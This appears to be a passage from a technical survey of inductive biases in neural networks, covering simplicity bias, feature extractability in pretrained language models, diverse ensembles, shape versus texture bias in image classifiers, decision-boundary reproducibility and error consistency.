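On drawings of simple shapes, a fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer all classified almost entirely by colour. The residual network also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. This ranking was stable over ten random initializations. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale took its place.

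On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. If ethnicity happens to correlate with the label in a developer's training data, the classifier could therefore rely on it, even if age would predict the label equally well. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect scores on ordinary test images, so the networks were probably also using a feature that nobody had labelled. As with the all-English spam messages, the test could rank only the cues its designers had listed.

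To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is. They trained residual networks of different sizes and recorded how many parameters it took to fit the cue with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn simple cues because far more settings of their weights implement them. To test this, they disturbed the weights of networks that used shape, scale or orientation, then retrained them on the ambiguous data. With larger disturbances, the retrained networks relied increasingly on colour, while networks that started out using colour kept using it. Both results match the tendency to learn colour over the other cues. But shape-based networks withstood larger disturbances than scale-based ones,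 even though networks are more likely to learn scale than shape when both predict the label.

The parameter counts describe how hard each cue is for a residual network that receives pixels. Orientation needs more parameters there because the network has to compute it from the outline of the shape. If the angle were one of the inputs, orientation might need fewer parameters than colour. How simple colour is depends partly on the network and the input coding, so its simplicity can't by itself explain why networks favour it.

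### How much evidence a language model needs

Pretraining also affects which features are easy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied a target feature that always determines the label and a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. Without counterexamples, both features fit the training data equally well. The researchers then replaced some of the training data with counterexamples, which have the spurious feature but not the target feature, and measured how many a model needed before it stopped using the spurious feature.

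A feature is extractable if a model can learn it quickly and accurately. Extractability is measured by the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a list of inputs they already have. A classifier trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next batch, and each label takes more bits to send the lower the probability the classifier gave it. If the classifier learns the feature after a few examples, the whole list takes few bits.

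The first experiments trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the number 2 appeared, which took about 400 bits to encode for a list of 200,000 sequences.

| Target feature | Cost in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 |
| Some two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
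| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier takes 200,000 bits, so for the last two targets, using the classifier's predictions took more bits than sending the labels without them. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early batches.

How hard each feature was to learn predicted the results well. The network made no errors on the target "the number 1 appears" once 200 training sequences, or 0.1% of the data, were counterexamples to the spurious feature. But when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it still relied on the spurious feature even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

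Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to recognize grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 datasets, the target was agreement between verb and subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while the same sentence with "wounds" has only the spurious one. Across the datasets, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable relative to the spurious feature.

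Lovering and colleagues conclude that extractability after pretraining can serve as a measure of a pretrained model's inductive bias. They measured extractability by training the model on each feature separately, letting all its weights change. They found that how fast a model learns two features separately predicts which one it will use when they occur together. This is useful because researchers can take these measurements before fine-tuning a classifier on the ambiguous data, but it doesn't explain why the model learns one feature faster.

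### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

These experiments measure simplicity in different ways. Shah and colleagues use the number of cuts, Scimeca and colleagues the number of parameters, and Lovering and colleagues the number of bits. In the experiments with missing truth-table rows, Abbe and colleagues rank functions by degree. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations were confined to partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature, and they propose a formal definition for networks with one hidden layer.

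The amplification experiments are hard to explain by saying that networks prefer simple functions. Both features need exactly one straight cut, so a preference for fewer cuts can't explain why networks favour the amplified one. Linear models, whose boundaries are always straight, also had the least shortcut bias. A preference for simple functions is therefore different from a preference for easy features, although the two often lead to the same classifier.

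In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined the bias toward simple functions in untrained networks. They gave networks random weights, computed the output at every point of a regular grid, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways. The first breaks the pattern into waves and averages their frequencies, the second breaks it into polynomials and averages their orders, and the third measures how far a compression algorithm can shrink it. The three measures agreed closely.

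Networks with ReLU units almost always produced simple patterns, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Width had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and they found it practically useless when trained.

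"Neural Redshift" concludes that networks have no inherent simplicity bias. Each architecture favours functions of a particular level of complexity, and popular components happen to make that level low. The paper also reports that the complexity of the functions an architecture computes with random weights correlates strongly with the complexity of the functions it learns.

Neither this result nor Shah and colleagues' refutes the other, though they seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues found that tanh networks relied on the linear feature as exclusively as ReLU networks did, but their tanh networks had only two layers and ordinary starting weights, and the complexity of tanh networks grows with depth and weight size. Random functions also don't show which of two planted features a network will learn.

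In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for the best activation function for a given task, meaning the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. They defined the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data, with new starting weights and a new data split each time.

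On four standard image classification datasets, the search gained very little over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very close to the widely used GELU. But when the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten options, the learned functions were clearly better than ReLU and produced more complex solutions. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, although the best level of complexity varied by dataset. Teney and colleagues also report that when a shortcut was present, different learned functions could steer a network towards different image features.

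The outer loop learns from labelled data, so these gains come from fitting the bias to the task, as the no-free-lunch results would lead us to expect. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that even among image tasks, the role of simplicity bias has to be worked out separately for different types of task.

This evidence is consistent with the claim that networks with ReLU-like units and standard training tend to learn smooth, low-frequency functions and to rely on whichever predictive feature they learn fastest. Which feature that is depends on the architecture, the input coding and any pretraining, so an experimenter has to measure it. The evidence contradicts the broader claim that neural networks prefer simple functions as a general rule.

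### Training classifiers to extrapolate differently

If a learner returns the easy-feature classifier every time, averaging repeated training runs won't help. Shah and colleagues tested this with a linear feature so noisy that the best threshold on it was only 75% accurate, together with 7-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. Single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored 75%, because all the networks made the same mistakes.

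Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, train several classifiers together and penalize them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input. At each training input, a classifier's gradient is the direction in which a small step raises its score fastest. Two classifiers are locally independent if a small step along one's gradient leaves the other's score unchanged, which means that their gradients are at right angles. The training objective adds up the usual prediction losses and, for every pair of classifiers f and g, a penalty of

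λ × average of cos²(angle between the gradients of f and g)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the spam example, suppose two straight boundaries cross at right angles at the centre of the square, and both classify the training messages correctly. Unless a boundary runs exactly through the unseen corners, one gives the same labels as "link alone" and the other the same labels as "sender alone", so they label both kinds of unseen message differently. A third boundary could not be at right angles to both, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions.

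On two-dimensional data with large gaps, Ross and colleagues found that ordinary retraining gave nearly identical boundaries, while their method gave clearly different ones with little or no loss of training accuracy. An older method, which rewards classifiers for making different predictions on the training data, changed the boundaries within the data but not in the gaps.

They also tested the method on five standard datasets, training on the half of the examples closest to the origin and testing on examples from the outer half. On radar data from the ionosphere, the AUC rose from 0.87 with ordinary retraining to 0.96, and on a dataset of mushrooms from 0.92 to 0.96. On the other three datasets the difference was 0.01 or less. Ross and colleagues chose the size of each ensemble and the strength of the penalty using labelled examples from the outer half, so even these results depended on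 some labels from outside the training range. (The competing methods had the same help.)

The penalty can make classifiers differ, but it doesn't show which one is right. Unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used can show where the candidates disagree, and someone can then label a few of those inputs. If exactly one of eight candidates is right and the labels are reliable, three well-chosen inputs can be enough to find it, because each label can eliminate half of the remaining candidates. At worst, each label eliminates only one, and it takes seven. A person who knows the subject may be able to choose without new labels, for example by ruling out a skin-cancer classifier that responds to surgical ink. If the labels eliminate all eight, none of the candidates had the right boundary, and the only remaining option is to make the classifiers differ in some other way.

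## Shape against texture in image classifiers

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a network trained on such photographs could rely on either. Unlike the slabs that Shah and colleagues built into their data, these cues occur naturally, and nobody knows exactly how well each one predicts the label. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) still separates them at test time, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

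Convolutional networks could classify images with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. These findings didn't fit the assumption, common among researchers at the time, that the networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing just because that kind of image is unfamiliar. Images with conflicting shape and texture cues look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

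### A cat with elephant skin

The experiment started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 images of textures, from 16 everyday categories. The texture image for an elephant shows its skin, but a bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture image shows many bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm then altered each object photograph until its local patterns matched those of a texture image. This produced five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in total. The shape and texture come from the same category in 80 of these images and from different categories in the other 1,200.

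An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. The shape bias is

shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on a category. The instructions favored neither shape nor texture, and the participants' shape bias was 95.9%. The networks, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, had shape biases of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a residual network with 50 layers) and 17.2% for VGG-16.

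A second group of ten people, told to go by shape, answered almost exactly like the first. A third group, told to go by texture, still had a substantial shape bias. When Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture images instead of using style transfer, the networks' texture bias was weaker, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the experimenter mixes the cues.

### Trials that match neither cue

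The formula leaves out every trial on which the answer matches neither cue. Suppose someone tests a network on 1,000 conflicting images, changes its training, and tests it again, with these invented results:

| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 500 | 200 | 37.5% |
| After | 240 | 80 | 680 | 75% |

The shape bias has doubled, but the network recognises fewer shapes than before. It has mostly lost its ability to recognise textures.

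Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so it can be higher simply because a network chooses the texture less often. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report the two kinds of answer separately in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape on 11.7% of trials and the texture on 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. They also tested a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels, by predicting how far each photograph had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained with labels. It chose the shape on 14.2% of trials, against 13.5% for the network trained with labels, and the texture on 29.8%, against 48.2%. If it had chosen the texture as often as the network trained with labels, its shape bias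 would have been 22.8%.

The number of permitted answers also affects measured shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested convolutional networks on the same images with two sets of permitted answers. When the networks could use all their ImageNet labels, they identified the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21%. When they had to choose among the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set.

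### What changes the shape bias

A low shape bias doesn't by itself reveal an inductive bias, because texture may predict ImageNet's labels better than shape does. Texture does predict them well. A BagNet is a modified residual network that can only use small patches of an image and can't relate distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A BagNet trained and tested on the repainted images scored 10.0% by the same measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

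Hermann and colleagues tested more directly whether shape or texture is easier to learn. They trained networks to classify images with conflicting cues by either shape or texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, because the two cues then differ only in scale. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet also learned it faster and from fewer examples. So these architectures don't make shape harder to learn in general.

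One cause of the texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in training that shows the network a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop can cut off most of an object's outline but still show plenty of its surface. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of experiments, they kept random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, which raised the shape bias to 62.2%. This time the network did recognise more shapes, with shape answers rising from 11.7% to 38.3% of trials, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

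SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations explain the gain better than the training objective does. Replacing convolution with attention over small neighbourhoods lowered shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

Vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image interact directly, usually have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a vision transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They also tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model and answer questions about pictures.

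*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) examines classifiers made from text-to-image generators. Such a classifier picks the label whose description best accounts for the image. The paper reports a higher shape bias for all three of its generators than for the previous record holder, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues had presented that model as the closest to people on this measure in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023).

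| Classifier | Published | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Parti | 2023 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | 2023 | 93% |
| Imagen | 2023 | 99% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2024 | about 60% |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | 2024 | 53% to 74% |

These models differ in architecture, size, training data and objective, so the table can't show which difference matters. Comparing a vision-language model with its own image encoder is better controlled. Shape bias differed significantly in only four of eleven such pairs. It was higher in the vision-language model in two of them and lower in the other two, each time by less than ten percentage points. A vision-language model's shape bias evidently comes mostly from its encoder.

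Wording can still shift it. With prompts that favoured one cue, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on accuracy. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape. The weights were the same throughout, so the shape bias of a vision-language model is really a property of the model together with its prompt. (The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old.)

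In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested the image encoders of three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels or captions. When shape and texture conflicted, all three DINOv2 models relied more on shape, but only one OpenCLIP model differed significantly from an even split between the two. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that image classifiers distilled from event data, which emphasise edges, shifted from texture towards shape and came close to people's answers.

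### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the images with conflicting shape and texture measure only which cue a classifier prefers, not how much it depends on either, and that they measure this preference badly. A classifier that prefers texture to shape may still classify well without texture.

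They object that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may depend on those cues instead. It also covers the whole image with the texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) independently support this second objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Removing the texture from the background consistently raised shape bias across 86 networks, with no change to the networks. The rise was about as large as the gain from training on stylized images.

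Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 blocks and shuffling the blocks. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people also viewed the images, under conditions similar to those used for the networks. The table gives accuracy under each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

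| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

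The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy on images with smoothed textures but little more than a quarter after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape (the outlines of parts) and aren't inherently biased towards texture.

The first of these two numbers is weak support for that conclusion. In the study's own measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes reduce a cue without eliminating it. Comparing the network with people under the same change avoids this problem. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only a fiftieth, so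 this network depends more than people do on the fine detail that the filter removes.

The shuffle is better evidence against the claim that texture was sufficient. It leaves the texture inside each block intact, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should lose little accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. On images 224 pixels wide, the network could still recognise most objects from blocks of about 75 pixels, but not from blocks of about 37 pixels. The artificial edges between blocks may account for some of the loss, but they would have to account for most of it for texture to have been sufficient.

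Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. The original experiment treats an image of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, so a network that recognises one of those bottles by its outline gives a "texture" answer. In the later study, the same network would count as relying on local shape. The results of both studies are compatible with a network that recognises pieces of objects but makes little use of how the pieces fit together.

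Training also changed these results. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained after the 6 × 6 shuffle, bringing it nearly to the level of a vision transformer. Some modern recipes hide random blocks of each training image, which may have prepared the networks for this test. Burgert and colleagues also trained the same architecture with the same basic recipe on other kinds of image. Networks for medical images tended to depend more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images on texture. These differences suit the tasks, since a skin lesion's colour is informative and a field has no characteristic outline.

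Kim and colleagues agree with part of this critique. On a new set of test images, they found a texture preference of 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, almost an even split, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting images. But they object that the suppression experiments don't fully account for low-level texture. *The Shape of Events* adopts the distinction between preference and reliance and describes its result only as a shift in preference.

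### Testing each cue by itself

Each of the new images from Kim and colleagues contains only one cue. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, test texture. An image scores 1 if the network ranks the correct label first among all labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/10 if it ranks it tenth. The average over a cue's images is the network's sensitivity to that cue. Because the cues are scored separately, a network can score high on both or low on both, which the original ratio would conceal.

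This separation changed the conclusion about adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to small, deliberate changes in the input. Adversarial training raised shape preference on the conflicting images more than methods designed to promote it, but on the new images it had no significant effect on preference and didn't raise sensitivity to either cue.

Kim and colleagues validated their benchmark largely by checking that training methods expected to promote the use of shape raised the shape score. This is a reasonable sanity check, but it can't show that the expectations were right. The benchmark also has no images in which shape and texture conflict, and its shape and texture images come from different categories. It measures what a network can recognise from one cue, so it can't replace a test of which cue determines the classification when a single image contains both.

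Doshi and colleagues designed a test of whole-object shape in which texture can't help. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing gets about one pair in 81 right.

| Network | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
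|---|---|
| BagNets | 1 to 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 17 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 44 |
| SigLIP vision transformer, trained with captions | 56 |

The ImageNet-trained transformer and SigLIP had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs, 76.35% and 74.96%, so they are another pair of classifiers that an in-distribution test barely distinguishes. The best networks approached the human score. The BagNets' low scores also rule out the possibility that networks identified the animal from the small patterns where two pieces meet.

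Training on stylized images, adversarial training, and a method that keeps only the most active units all raised shape bias, but none of them raised the anagram score much. Across the 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can therefore learn to prefer shape over texture without getting better at using the arrangement of an object's parts.

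Doshi and colleagues tested how DINOv2 solves the anagrams by restricting which patches could exchange information in one part of the network at a time. The score dropped sharply when each patch in the middle layers could use only its nearest neighbours, but hardly changed when each could use only more distant patches. This is good evidence that DINOv2 combines information from across the image.

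The comparison between networks is harder to interpret. The anagrams look like paintings on a grey background, and a network trained on captioned images from the web was probably trained on many more paintings than one trained on ImageNet. SigLIP also labelled the images by comparing them with text, whereas the other networks used classifiers trained on ImageNet. These differences, rather than how the networks process shape, may explain some of the gap.

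### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images coped better than an ordinary one with noise, low contrast and most other distortions they tried, and they attributed this to its reliance on shape. Their results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, fit this explanation less well. The network trained only on stylized images had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, despite its much higher shape bias. Training on both stylized and ordinary images lowered the error to 69.3, but the wider variety of training images could explain that improvement without shape bias.

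In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for a general relationship between networks' biases and their generalization by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On most other tests, adversarially trained networks followed a different trend from the rest. They also cite an earlier augmentation method that raised shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. They conclude that neither shape bias nor any of the other biases they tested explains generalization by itself.

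Hermann and colleagues had earlier found the opposite: among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with a higher shape bias were more accurate on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues reproduced both trends on the conflicting images, this one by varying the architecture and the other by varying the training. The trends are compatible because a better architecture may extract more of every kind of information, including shape, while blurring and distorting the training images makes texture less useful and somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. A correlation across a mixed collection of networks therefore depends on which networks it includes.

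The anagram score had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and it predicted three other measures better than shape bias did. But the 86 networks varied in architecture, training method and amount of data, which limits what these correlations can show. A network trained on a huge collection of images may be good at anagrams and robust to noise for separate reasons.

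### Comparing people with machines

The original experiment became famous for the contrast between 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by having people and networks classify the same images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix, followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise limits the brain's later processing of the image, because a network with a single forward pass has no such processing.

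Other conditions still differed. People answered by clicking on icons of the 16 categories, and Burgert and colleagues point out that the icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to match shapes when they weren't sure. Their own study used written names and added a "not clear" button, but it tested weakened cues instead of conflicting ones, so its results don't show how much the icons mattered.

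The textures may also have been hard for people to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the original conflicting images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People who can't recognise a texture will rarely give it as their answer, even if they would otherwise go by texture. This could also help explain why the group told to go by texture kept choosing shapes.

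Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a difference in behaviour need not reflect a difference in underlying ability, and that a fair comparison should place humans and machines under similar constraints. Texture bias is an example. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity in a late layer of ResNet-50, and it identified the shape in 66.2% of images whose shape and texture conflicted. The network itself classified only 16.3% of them by shape. Information about shape had reached the late layers, but the network made little use of it in its final classification.

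*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier finding that people and networks differ in how suddenly they fail to recognise an object as an image patch gets smaller. The difference did not hold under more similar testing conditions. No similar adjustment can equalise visual experience. People have spent years seeing objects move, turn and change in the light, while an ImageNet network has seen still photographs, often in random crops. Hermann and colleagues suspect that much of the gap in shape bias comes from this difference. Even if the gap closed, people and networks could still make mistakes on different images, which a separate measure called error consistency assesses.

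In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks the same new categories of unfamiliar objects, where both shape and another feature predicted the category. People learned from shape and often overlooked the other feature, even when it was the better predictor. The networks relied more on the other feature than on shape, and their reliance on it grew as it became more predictive. This was true even of networks whose earlier training had given them a shape bias.

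A network with a high shape bias therefore doesn't necessarily learn as people do. The human preference for shape isn't always an advantage, either. People who ignored the more predictive feature behaved much like the networks of Shah and colleagues, which relied on the easy feature even when it was the worse predictor.

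## Drawing the class regions between images

The tests for shape and texture compare cues that the experimenter chose in advance. Mapping the label a classifier gives to every point in some part of the input space requires no hypothesis about features. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew such maps in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

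### A plane through three photographs

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Three images, such as an airplane, a frog and a bird, determine a plane in that space. Somepalli and colleagues chose three training images at random and had a network classify a grid of points in the plane through them. They coloured each point by its predicted label, so the decision boundary is where the colour changes.

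Each point in the plane is an image, a weighted mixture of the three photographs. In the middle of the triangle, each photograph has a weight of one third, and the airplane, the frog and the bird show through one another. Like the earlier blend of a cat and a truck, these mixtures lie outside the training support, except very close to the photographs. They also have no correct label, so the map shows how the network's inductive bias leads it to label the space between training images. Training on blends of two images, a method called mixup, brings some of these points into the training distribution. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup gave the same label as one trained without it at 77% of points.

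The plane has to pass through real images because the predicted class rarely changes across most of the input space. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images with shuffled pixels, they found large, uniform regions. One DenseNet labelled all their images of random noise "bird". They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly must give nearly the same output over most of the input space. Suppose pixel values and a network's score both lie between 0 and 1, and the score can change by at most 0.18 per unit of distance. More than 99% of noise images must then score within 0.2 of the median, even though the score could rise from 0 to 1 over about a quarter of the distance between two typical noise images.

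### Seeds, architectures and optimizers

Somepalli and colleagues compare two networks using a reproducibility score, the share of points in a plane that both networks label the same way, averaged over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. They liken the score to "intersection over union", but their formula is percentage agreement. If two networks agree on 80% of points, the score is 0.80, whereas a true intersection over union would be 0.67.

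Networks with the same architecture but different random seeds produced similar maps, especially if they were convolutional. Different kinds of architecture produced visibly different maps. In a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolution nor attention) both had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked. Fully connected networks split the plane into many small pieces.

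The table shows the agreement between training runs of the same architecture under three optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. SAM adds a step to the standard optimizer, SGD, to look for weights where small changes hardly increase the training loss.

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
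| VGG | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Adding SAM to SGD raised agreement for all four networks, though hardly at all for the vision transformer. Somepalli and colleagues also report that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, but their figures show this for only two of the four networks.

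Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images, the sum of their error rates, but they disagreed on 16.3% of points in the planes. A more accurate architecture isn't always more reproducible. The MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer, but separately trained copies of it agreed less often.

The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret because accuracy also varied. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. However, the two networks' accuracies were 95.3% and 75.5%, so they must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Their maps may differ partly because ResNet-18 had learned the task much better. VGG and ResNet-18 were closer in accuracy, and their maps were very similar.

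Distillation, which trains a "student" network on the outputs of a trained "teacher", also affected the boundary. Almost every student's map was closer to its teacher's map than an identically initialized network's was when trained in the usual way. The teacher's outputs evidently contain information about where its boundary runs between the training images.

### Why middling width is the least reproducible

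Somepalli and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18, which is set by a parameter k that equals 64 in the standard network. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, the same ones in every run, and tested on correct labels. Test error fell until k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10 and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

Near the peak, the maps broke up into many small regions that changed from one random seed to the next. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions, and these changed less between seeds. At k = 4, the network can't fit the wrong labels, so it learns mainly the broad pattern, which is the same in every run. At k = 10, it can just barely fit most of the training data, and the irregular boundaries this requires depend on its initial weights. A much wider network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to select a smooth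 one.

The wider networks fitted almost all the wrong labels with fewer regions, so fitting wrong labels doesn't require the fragmentation. As width increased beyond k = 10, mislabelled images lay farther from the boundary while test error fell. This supports Somepalli and colleagues' view that the peak in test error comes mainly from unstable boundaries away from the mislabelled images. When all the labels were correct, they found only a slight dip in reproducibility and no second descent in test error, so intermediate width is a serious problem mainly when labels are noisy.

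### Measuring whether classifiers make the same mistakes

Error consistency compares classifiers without a map, using ordinary test items. It asks whether two classifiers are right and wrong on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would produce. The measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

where p_obs is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent.

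Suppose two classifiers are each 95% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.95² = 90.25% of items and both wrong on 0.05² = 0.25%, so p_exp is 90.5%. If they actually match on 95% of items, κ = (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47. Both are then wrong on 2.5% of items, which is half of each classifier's errors. κ would be 1 if they shared all their errors and 0 if they shared only as many as chance predicts.

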